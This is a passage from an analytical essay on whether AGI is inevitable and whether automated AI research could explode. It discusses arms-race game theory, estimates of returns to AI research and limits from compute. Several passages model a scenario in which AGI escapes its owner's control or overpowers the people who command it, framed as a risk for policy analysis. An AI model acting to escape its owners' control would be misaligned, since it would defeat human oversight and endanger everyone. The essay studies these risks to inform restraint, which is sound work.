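AI companies are another exception. They can use a new model in their own research on the day they finish training it, so AI could improve explosively inside a few data centres while hospitals and law firms carried on as before. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra describes Narayanan's view that the outside world also slows development, since self-driving cars and travel-booking agents have to learn from real failures, and the public may not want to be experimented on. That argument is persuasive for products that act in the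 world, but it applies much less to AI research, most of which happens on computers the companies own.

The sharpest disagreement is over what would follow such an explosion. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, predicts in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that a self-improvement loop will begin within two to ten years and produce systems so capable that arguments about what AI can't do will no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the obstacles are outside the technology, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. That seems right about laws and public consent, but less so about obstacles that more skilled labour could remove, such as the need to build products or train staff. In a footnote, they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

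By September 2026, Narayanan saw slowness partly as something to protect. He thinks it is good that humans remain a bottleneck in AI research, because this gives people enough chances to check what the systems are doing. He would rather governments regulate research loops that run without people than limit compute.

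## The arguments for and against inevitability

Narayanan hopes that people will remain a bottleneck in AI research, which assumes that somebody could keep them there. Those who call AGI unstoppable deny that anyone could. Their argument doesn't require an explosion, since slow progress that nobody could halt would also lead to AGI.

### The argument in steps

Defenders of the claim seldom set it out in full. A fair reconstruction has four premises and a conclusion:

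1. AI tools spread because they pay.
2. Each improvement makes the next one cheaper.
3. Whoever stops loses to whoever continues.
4. No one can stop everyone.
5. Therefore, once AI tools are widespread, development will continue until it reaches AGI.

The argument also assumes that AGI is attainable and that companies competing to sell useful tools will end up building it. The first two premises show at most that AGI is the default outcome, so the claim that nobody could prevent it depends on the other two.

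Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture is the usual source for the idea that a possible technology will eventually arrive. Bostrom argues that neglecting a field doesn't put its results permanently out of reach. He suggests that researchers may reach the same capability by an indirect route, or that general progress may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort succeeds. For example, if governments closed every AI laboratory, faster chips made for other purposes and better brain science would still make AGI easier to build.

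The conjecture applies only as long as research continues, so it isn't evidence about whether people could stop that research. People might also obtain a capability and not use it. The conjecture is still a good reason to think that a ban limited to AI research would become harder to maintain over time.

### The stream and the valley

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, go much further. They write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream that will eventually reach the valley floor, whatever barriers people put in its way. Like Gwern, they expect AI that needs no human help to outcompete tools that need it.

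Those who argue for inevitability cite evidence that inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the compute to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. Isolated societies also develop similar technologies and institutions. When the Spanish reached the Aztecs, both had irrigation, street grids, currency and tax officials.

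This is good evidence that one inventor's refusal rarely matters. If Hall had never worked on aluminium, Héroult would still have made it cheap. But nobody was trying to prevent cheap aluminium, so the example is little evidence of what happens when many people want to prevent something. A list of inventions also leaves out whatever people could have invented but didn't. Grace (2022) points out in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that even very valuable discoveries can go undeveloped for years. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

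Barnett and colleagues sensibly propose testing the claim of inevitability against technologies that have no good substitute and bring a quick, overwhelming advantage. They set aside nuclear power, because other fuels do the same job, and human cloning, because its benefits would take decades to arrive. But if a technology that people have refrained from using counts as merely delayed, as their answer on cloning suggests, it is hard to see what could ever refute the claim.

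The political scientist Allan Dafoe offers a more careful account of why technology can seem to develop by itself. In his account, which he calls military–economic adaptationism, economic and military competition limits which technologies and ways of organising a society can last. He also thinks determinists and their critics can both be right, depending on the timescale. Rivalry may leave societies little choice about whether to industrialise over centuries, even though a few ministers or company directors may decide a great deal within a decade. If competition drives this process, anything that weakens competition also reduces the pressure on societies to adopt new technologies.

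Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, objects that Barnett and colleagues treat humanity's present inability to act together as permanent, when a civilisation that learned to coordinate could choose its path. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, makes the smaller claim that people can steer which technologies come first. Barnett and colleagues deny even this, since they expect roughly the same technologies to arrive in roughly the same order whatever anyone does. Bostrom's conjecture does not support their view about order, because it concerns only what people eventually obtain, and he thinks the consequences may depend on the order. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes about AGI's future are largely philosophical disagreements about the history of technology, which describes this dispute well.

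### When racing is the best reply

The premise that whoever stops loses has a standard form in game theory. The table uses numbers from Grace's version of an arms race. Two countries, A and B, can each build a weapon or hold back. Building lowers a country's result by 1. A country that builds alone takes everything the other has, which is worth 10. In each cell, A's result comes first.

| | B holds back | B builds |
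|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| **A builds** | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

If B holds back, A gets 9 by building and 0 by holding back. If B builds, A loses 1 by building and 10 by holding back. Building is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both build and both lose 1, though each would prefer that neither built. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each country gains by breaking it.

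Many people picture the AGI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham, Kavner and Moon make the comparison in the title of their paper, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who called an international safety treaty "fanciful".

Unlike an ordinary weapon, however, AGI might escape its owner's control. Suppose that if anyone builds AGI, there is a 50% chance it escapes and destroys everything both countries have. A country that builds alone still pays 1, then has an even chance of losing 10 or gaining 10, so on average it loses 1. If both build, each loses 6 on average.

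| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **A builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Now each country's best choice is to copy the other. Racing is still the best reply to racing, since losing 6 is better than losing 10, and a country that stops alone still does worse than a rival that continues. But if neither country builds, neither has a reason to start, so mutual restraint is stable too. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma.

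The game the countries are in depends on the chance of disaster. With Grace's other numbers unchanged, it is a prisoner's dilemma if that chance is below 45% and a trust dilemma if it is between 45% and 90%. Above 90%, building is a mistake whatever the other side does. The physicist Max Tegmark thinks we are near that extreme. In 2024 he called the contest between the United States and China a suicide race, because both lose if either one finishes, and argued that companies are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. He therefore thinks each country should, for its own sake, ban AI it can't control, as it already bans unsafe drugs, and promote controllable tools instead, and that a treaty could come later.

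Few people put the chance of disaster as high as 45%, but that threshold is too high because, in Grace's numbers, extinction is no worse than losing everything to a rival. If the loss from extinction is set at 100 instead of 10, mutual restraint becomes stable once the chance of disaster passes about 8%. The upper limit stays at 90% because, in this simple game, holding back doesn't reduce the danger if the other country builds anyway. Fear of extinction can therefore make an agreement stable without giving either country a reason to stop alone.

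### How much trust a country needs

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual case for racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, undermines itself. It assumes that superintelligence would let its owner overpower a nuclear state. If so, a rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, a system that escaped control could overpower its owner, and the few people in command of such a system could overthrow their own government. The more power superintelligence would give its owner, the worse these dangers are, and the more both sides would gain by not racing.

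They give an example of why the race might happen anyway. Suppose American leaders see a 10% risk of losing control of their own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, they will build theirs. They would decide differently if they were more confident that China would hold back.

In the second table, A should hold back if it is at least 80% sure that B will. If extinction counts as a loss of 100, the threshold drops to 8%, because a failed agreement leaves A only slightly worse off than a race would, while a successful one saves both countries from catastrophe. This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that checks on compliance wouldn't have to be perfect. But the argument requires leaders to believe in the danger, since a leader who thinks the risk is 1% still faces the first game.

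Grace also tested whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race. In one of her examples, the country does best by putting all its effort into safety, even though it then has no chance of finishing first and uncontrolled AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom. This is because half the benefit of its safety work reaches the rival, and a win by a safer rival is better than a reckless win of its own. Grace doubts that her models are very good, and this result depends on the rival using the safety work.

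### What a race does to caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that choose how careful to be. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum μ and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to everyone else, where e is the teams' enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to all.

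Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is the level of enmity. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n with n teams. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that number is above 1, so teams take less care when there are more of them or more enmity between them.

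The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2, so that the range of capability is twice what a team can gain by dropping every precaution:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In these cases, knowing about rivals' progress makes the race more dangerous, because a leader who learns that a rival is close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. This complicates efforts to build trust through openness, though Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can hinder agreements.

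The model assumes a race, so it is not evidence that one is unavoidable, although it is often taken as such. Every team in the model builds AI and chooses only how carefully to do so. At maximum enmity, teams also consider a disaster no worse than a rival's success, so they have no more reason to fear a disaster than to fear losing.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) changes both assumptions. In its model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, which can be far worse than losing. If the states are equally capable and the winner takes everything, a race is the only stable outcome when a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each state would pause only if it trusted the other to pause too. Above 8.9 times, each would pause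 even if the other raced. These figures assume fairly little uncertainty about who would win, and more uncertainty makes pausing easier.

Unequal states behave differently. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, it pauses while the laggard races, hoping to overtake it, provided a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Diplomats who try to persuade only the leader could therefore neglect the state that would race.

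A state that pauses in this model can still win, only more slowly and with full safety. The model's "moratorium" is therefore closer to a careful race than to a world without superintelligence, and its stability doesn't show that countries could agree to do without the technology. The game also has only two players, who play it once. Roussel and colleagues expect that a third or fourth competitor would make pausing harder. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that including risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

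### From "nobody alone" to "nobody"

The premise that no one can stop everyone could mean that no single company or country can stop AGI by itself, which is probably true. But the argument works only if no group of them could stop it together, and this doesn't follow, just as voters together decide a national election even though no single voter can.

Barnett and colleagues make this slip near the start of their essay. They first describe their own company's choice as either hastening full automation or waiting while others bring it about. That may be accurate for a small firm. A few sentences later, they apply the same reasoning to humanity as a whole, though no one else would bring about full automation if humanity waited.

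Grace criticizes the same confusion in talk about what "we" should do. Americans often argue that the United States would gladly slow down but can't, because China would rush ahead. If that were true, she observes, China would be well placed to reduce the danger, since it could propose that both countries slow down and the United States would agree. What looks like a fixed obstacle to one government may be a choice that the other can make.

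The inference from what nobody can do alone to what nobody can do together can be repaired by adding a premise: every member of a possible coalition would do better by cheating, so the coalition would fall apart. This premise holds if the race is a prisoner's dilemma that the players can't change, but not if it is a trust dilemma, where nobody gains by cheating on a partner who is keeping the agreement.

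Grace adds that people often act alike without any agreement. Almost nobody eats sand, for example, and this takes no treaty because hardly anyone wants to. If leaders came to see uncontrolled AGI as bad for whoever builds it, good information might do much to prevent it. But persuasion would be harder in this case, because some builders would have to be convinced that the personal risk outweighs a chance at enormous wealth.

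### How the belief can make itself true

In a prisoner's dilemma, building is always better for a country, whatever its rival does, but in a trust dilemma the best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose leaders in both countries read that AGI is inevitable and conclude that the other side will certainly build it. Each then does best by building too, and the forecast comes true, although mutual restraint would have been just as stable if each had expected the other to hold back.

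In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, such a programme could prompt China to start racing.

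The belief also affects people outside government. Tegmark describes some AI safety researchers who reason that superintelligence is coming anyway, so their own company had better build it. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that a "veneer of inevitability" gives governments an excuse to do nothing about existing AI. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes the lecturer James O'Sullivan, who says that the loudest prophets of superintelligence are the people building it. Barnett and colleagues end their essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs and help accelerate the inevitable.

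Commercial interest doesn't make a claim false. The opposite belief is also dangerous, because a country that held back in the mistaken expectation that its rival would do the same would get the worst result in either table.

### For ever, and only once

Defenders of inevitability have a strong answer to these objections. Even if countries can agree not to build AGI, their agreement has to hold forever, because AGI has to be built only once. If an agreement has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it has about a 37% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting five centuries.

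This arithmetic assumes that the yearly risk stays the same. If it started at 5% and shrank by a tenth every year, as inspectors gained experience and the ban became normal, the agreement would have about a 60% chance of lasting for ever. Eventual failure is certain only if the yearly risk doesn't fall fast enough.

Yudkowsky expects the risk to grow instead. In a passage that Grace quotes, he warns that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be too, because chips are everywhere and published algorithms keep improving. He thinks restraint by the most powerful developers only delays the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stops worldwide. Falling costs make this the most serious form of the objection. A ban would probably slow the fall in costs, since much of it comes from AI research, but a treaty that began with a few giant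 companies might eventually have to cover thousands of small ones.

Grace replies that people too easily dismiss a temporary delay as worthless. Every extra year gives researchers time to work on controlling AI, and governments and public opinion can change a great deal in a few years. An agreement also need not be permanent if it is meant to hold only until someone knows how to build AGI safely. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter from October 2025 whose signatories include Hinton and Bengio, calls for a prohibition of this kind, to last until there is strong public support for the work and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

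Even a permanent ban on AGI could survive a violation if other countries noticed before the violator finished building it. That depends on what inspectors can detect and how governments would respond, which we can't determine from game theory.

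## Do ideas get harder to find faster than AI researchers multiply?

If automated AI research kept speeding itself up, inspectors would have far less time to catch a country building AGI. That acceleration depends on whether better software adds AI researchers faster than ideas get harder to find. Since 2025, several groups have used a standard equation from economics to estimate both rates.

### The growth equation

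Let A stand for the quality of AI software. Researchers usually measure it by how little compute it takes to train a model to a fixed level of performance, so if this year's methods need a third as much compute as last year's, A has tripled. For example, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training time needed to match GPT-2's skill at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

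Let E stand for research labour. The equation, which the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies, is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating some of one another's work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number makes progress only 1.6 times as fast. Ord uses the economists' name for this, the "stepping-on-toes effect", and calls the effect of β "fishing out", because researchers find the easy ideas first. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software, A^(−β) × E^λ. If β is 1 and the workforce stays the same size, every doubling of A halves the growth rate.

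Steady growth therefore needs a growing workforce. The growth rate stays constant if E^λ rises as fast as A^β, which happens when software doubles r = λ/β times for each doubling of the workforce. We can estimate r by dividing the historical growth rate of software by that of research effort.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If A doubles because each AI researcher needs half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, so E doubles too. Chan and colleagues reach the same result for software that makes AI more capable instead of reducing the compute it needs, but only by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to A, which they admit is questionable. If E is proportional to A, the equation becomes dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β), where c is a constant. The growth rate of A is then c × A^(λ−β), which rises as software improves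 if λ is greater than β, meaning r is above 1.

Forethought's toy model follows the same rule. Its researchers don't get in each other's way, so λ is 1, and r is about 1.7 in the version where progress explodes and 0.63 in the one where it fizzles out.

Here r always means λ/β, whereas Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both have a threshold at 1, and they are equal when β is 1, but they can otherwise differ widely. For the economy as a whole, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, which makes λ/β about 0.31 and Ord's exponent −0.65.

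### Seventeen months or nine years

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. They start from an estimate that software improvements now double training efficiency every 4.5 months. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. The table compares this with λ = 0.7 and β = 1.0, where r is 0.7 and each doubling takes 23% longer than the last.

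| Doubling | Months (r = 1.39) | Total | Months (r = 0.7) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 7.9 | 5.5 | 10.0 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 16.9 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 10.3 | 35.6 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.1 | 15.7 | 64.0 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 23.7 | 107.0 |

In the first case, progress after about 17 months is ten times as fast as at the start. In the second, the same 512-fold improvement takes nearly nine years, and by the end software is improving at less than a sixth of its original rate.

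In the first case, the equation makes A infinite less than two months after the ninth doubling. Ord's theorem rules that out for any loop whose generation time cannot fall below some fixed minimum, so real progress would have to diverge from the equation before then.

The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, but how quickly it does so also depends on λ. The example's λ of 1.40 means that doubling the researchers would more than double the rate of progress, which is hard to believe when people duplicate each other's work. With r still at 1.39, reaching ten times the speed would take about 23 months if λ were 1 and about 32 months if it were 0.7.

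The other is the 4.5 months, which is today's pace and so leaves out the jump in speed that Forethought expects when AI takes over the research. If that jump tripled the pace, every figure in the table would shrink to a third, and even with r at 0.7 the nine doublings would take three years.

### What other fields show

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, provides the best-known measurements of how hard ideas are to find. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, maintaining the same rate of progress has taken substantially more research effort in fields as different as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development.

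Rising research effort doesn't by itself put r below 1, although sceptics cite it as evidence against an explosion. The eighteenfold rise in effort that Thorstad cites for chips is a little over four doublings, while the capacity of chips doubled about 21 times over the same years. Dividing the doublings in capacity by the doublings in effort gives an r of about 5, so returns to research stayed far above the threshold of 1 even though ideas about chips got much harder to find.

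Chips did not explode because people designed them, so A did not feed back into E.

The figure of 5 is too high for the software loop. Chan and colleagues note that Bloom and his co-authors measured effort in money spent, which pays for equipment as well as people. Only labour would grow in a software explosion, so the relevant r is lower. The gap between about 5 for chips and 0.31 for the whole economy also shows how much r depends on the field, so it is risky to borrow a value for AI from anywhere else.

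### Estimates for AI software

The main estimates for AI come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), written for the research group Epoch AI. They looked at computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They measured the growth of research effort by counting the papers on each subject in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. They based the growth of A on earlier estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given performance had fallen.

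Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold of 1, but the uncertainty is large. The 90% interval lies entirely above 1 only for language models, where it runs from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields run from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71. The λ of 1.40 in the worked example is an average across these three fields. Ho and Whitfill concede that exponents above 1 are unrealistic and that the data can't determine λ and β separately, but they hope the ratio is more reliable.

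They also tried a second method for language models, using OpenAI's inputs since late 2022 instead of counting papers. The company's yearly spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, total research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, while software efficiency grew about threefold. That puts r at about 0.96, just under the threshold, even though language models were the field where counting papers had put r most clearly above it.

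Two reasonable measures of research effort therefore give opposite answers. The second method also implies that if compute for experiments stays fixed and matters as much as its share of spending suggests, adding AI researchers alone has a third as much effect, and all of these estimates drop below 1. How well labour can substitute for compute is a separate dispute. Two versions of the model in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gave conflicting results.

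### Why the estimates could be wrong in either direction

The most serious reason to think the estimates are too high is that compute grew quickly throughout the period they cover. Some improvements work only at large scale. The transformer, for example, brings large gains to models trained with a lot of compute but fairly small gains to models trained with little. If a better algorithm was useful only because companies had bought more chips to run it on, the estimates credit software with progress that was partly due to the chips, and r would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing.

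Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show how much this could matter. Let T be training compute, and suppose that capability equals T times the smaller of A and T. With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, even to a million, has no effect unless T also rises. If A and T had grown together in the past, the historical data would show no sign of this ceiling.

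They also give the best reply, which is that companies may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they were planning large training runs. If researchers, human or AI, had to work with a fixed stock of chips, they would look for improvements that work with that amount of computing power, as university laboratories with small budgets already do. This is plausible, but nobody has yet seen how fast such a search would go at the frontier.

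The estimates are probably too low because most leave out progress after the main phase of training, including better ways to refine a finished model and better scaffolding for its use of tools. These gains make AI better at research but are not counted in A.

A count of research effort can be too low or too high. Residual connections, a component of every modern language model, came from work on computer vision, so counting only papers on language misses some of the relevant effort. A wider count would include many papers that had nothing to do with language models. Ho and Whitfill suspect that the company figures give too low an estimate of r. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would reduce the measured growth in effort and raise the estimate.

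The value of r can also change. Chan and colleagues note that it must eventually drop below 1 as software approaches physical limits, though nobody knows how far off those are. It could drop sooner if AI is good at only part of the work. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts the compute for that step by a factor of a thousand, the total falls only by about half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", and they think spurts are likely because AI does best on improvements that a computer can check without much computation.

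### Separating more researchers from better ones

The standard equation assumes that enough weak researchers can substitute for any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible and replaces the single measure of progress with two. Efficiency is how much research a unit of compute yields on tasks AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks AI can do.

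Automating more tasks and making AI more efficient cannot substitute for each other. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 1,000 more. If AI becomes able to do every task but no more efficient, the company has the research capacity of 2,000 people and no way to grow further. If AI is instead unlimited in supply but can do only half the tasks, people have to do the rest. Under the value Tadepalli uses for how well work on one task substitutes for work on another, this caps research at about six times what the people could do alone. At 90% of tasks, the cap rises to about 370 times, so progress can continue for a long time without full automation, as long as the share left to people keeps shrinking fast enough.

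An explosion in this model therefore requires two versions of r, one for efficiency and one for capability, to both exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. For capability he estimates 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22, based on how quickly the length of tasks that AI can complete has grown. When he ran the model with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges, 49% of runs led to an explosion.

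That number mostly reflects ignorance, as Tadepalli more or less says. The breakdown behind it is more useful. Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of runs. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, and knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs combined.

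The model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, so it leaves out the important possibility that a shortage of chips for training or experiments could stop the loop. The 49% is best read as the chance of an explosion if those shortages don't matter.

### How many researchers can work at once

All these models assume that more researchers always help, even if each one helps less than the last. In the standard equation, a large enough workforce could make any amount of progress in a single day. Trammell (2026) disagrees in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He imagines a robot factory that adds engineers without limit. However many join, the factory will not be twice as productive ten minutes later, because somebody has to find an improvement, install it and test it before anyone can build on it.

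AI research has the same problem in two forms. Calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs side by side but don't shorten any of them. This contributes to the minimum generation time that Ord expects. Researchers also have to divide up the work, learn from one another's results and avoid repeating them. They can't avoid this coordination by trying every possible model at once, because even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models.

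Trammell adds a variable to the equation for parallelization technology, his term for whatever lets more researchers work usefully at the same time, such as good simulators or software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If a laboratory can run a million AI researchers but knows how to employ only 10,000, its progress depends on the 10,000. What happens after full automation then depends on how fast that limit rises.

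- If it rises at least as fast as the research workforce, the old rule holds and an r above 1 means an explosion.
- If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but later.
- If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely.

An r above 1 therefore no longer shows that a self-sustaining explosion will occur on fixed inputs, though an r below 1 still rules one out. Past data can't help much either, because human research workforces grew slowly enough that laboratories could generally find useful work for new people.

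It is unclear how soon the limit would matter. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since each new copy starts with everything the original knew and can read every colleague's logs at once. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time jump in the number that can work together. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. AI could also speed up research by becoming smarter rather than more numerous, and his limit would not prevent that. His argument is therefore stronger against the labour explosion that most models describe than against the intelligence explosion that Good had in mind.

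### How close current systems are

Full automation hasn't happened, so an estimate of r alone can't show whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues, mostly economists, derived a condition for AI progress to keep accelerating under partial automation, with no increase in staff or chips.

By their condition, acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers is above 1: the return to research, the gain in AI capability from better software, and the gain in research effort from more capable AI.

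1. **Return to research.** Software efficiency, research staff and compute for experiments have each roughly tripled every year, so they set the return at 1.
2. **Capability from software.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their figures imply that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
3. **Research effort from capability.** With a return of 1, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, which takes a gain of about 15% per point.

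They have almost no direct evidence on the third number, so they estimate it from what Anthropic's engineers reported. The company's best models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, the productivity benefit from AI was not clearly above zero. In a survey, engineers later said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, while 15% per point would have produced a roughly tenfold gain.

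By this estimate, the loop is not yet self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the loop further from the threshold. But they think the gain per point is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

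The result depends even more on the choice of estimates than that suggests. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list has software improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. If it is right and research effort still only triples, the return to research is about 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and a gain of 9% would exceed it. If software improves threefold and engineers have become only twice as productive, as the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers suggests, the gain is about 4% per point, less than a third of the threshold in that case. The published figures therefore allow a loop anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.2 times the necessary strength. Even the low end is above Naam's estimate that the loop would have to become five to ten times stronger, which puts it at 0.1 to 0.2 times the necessary strength.

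### The experiment that would settle r

Companies could narrow this range by publishing more. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to disclose the training compute of models released since 2024 and how they divide their research budgets among people, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. They found no public data on spending on the last of these. But better records would still describe years in which software, staff and chips all grew together, so separating their effects requires varying one while holding the others fixed.

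Each proposal so far covers part of the problem. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets. Cunningham and colleagues would randomise both labour and compute between teams, and note that using AI labour would make this cheaper. Trammell would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for the same length of time. His example is NanoGPT, a small open-source language model that people compete to train as fast as possible.

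A combined version could measure λ and β separately. The experimenters would fix the total compute for experiments and the AI model that does the research. To find λ, they would start different-sized groups of agents from the same version of the software. If 16 times as many agents improved it 8 times as fast, λ would be 0.75. To find β, they would start groups of the same size from versions of different quality. If software that was already 16 times better improved at a quarter of the rate, β would be 0.5, and r would be 1.5. They could also find Trammell's limit by enlarging the groups until extra agents stopped helping.

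An early result on NanoGPT shows that changing only one of these would not be enough. Agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, while human contributors kept finding gains at about $2,500 for each 1%. The agents may have used up the ideas within their reach, or they may have spent the extra effort repeating failed attempts. A single run is not enough to distinguish these explanations, which have different consequences for r.

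An AI model that had read about later discoveries would improve an old version of NanoGPT faster than it could without that knowledge, which would make ideas seem to get harder to find more quickly than they do. The experimenters would therefore have to start with the best current version and let the agents create the better versions themselves. They would also have to repeat the test on larger models, because r may differ between a program that trains in minutes and one that trains for three months. Only the leading companies have enough chips to do that, and they would have to divert those chips from building their next models.

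## Do computing power, experiments and factories limit the speed?

AI companies already have to divide their chips between testing ideas and training their next model. Millions of AI researchers would make this harder, since each would need chips to run on and more for its experiments. The growth equation doesn't include this competition for chips.

Cunningham and colleagues list four shortages that could slow the software loop: people for the work AI can't do, and compute for experiments, for running AI researchers, and for training. AI labour can also be expensive. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day.

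The chips are scarce too. The head of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, said that demand "has outstripped what we can supply" (quoted in Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

An episode in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggests that its researchers have more experiments waiting than chips to run them on. In August 2026, new security rules restricted work on models of the Astra class. Over the next week, the number of chips assigned to those models in one kind of training fell by 59%, but researchers quickly moved other projects onto the freed chips, offsetting about 85% of the drop. One week of data doesn't show how useful those projects were.

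### Substitutes and complements

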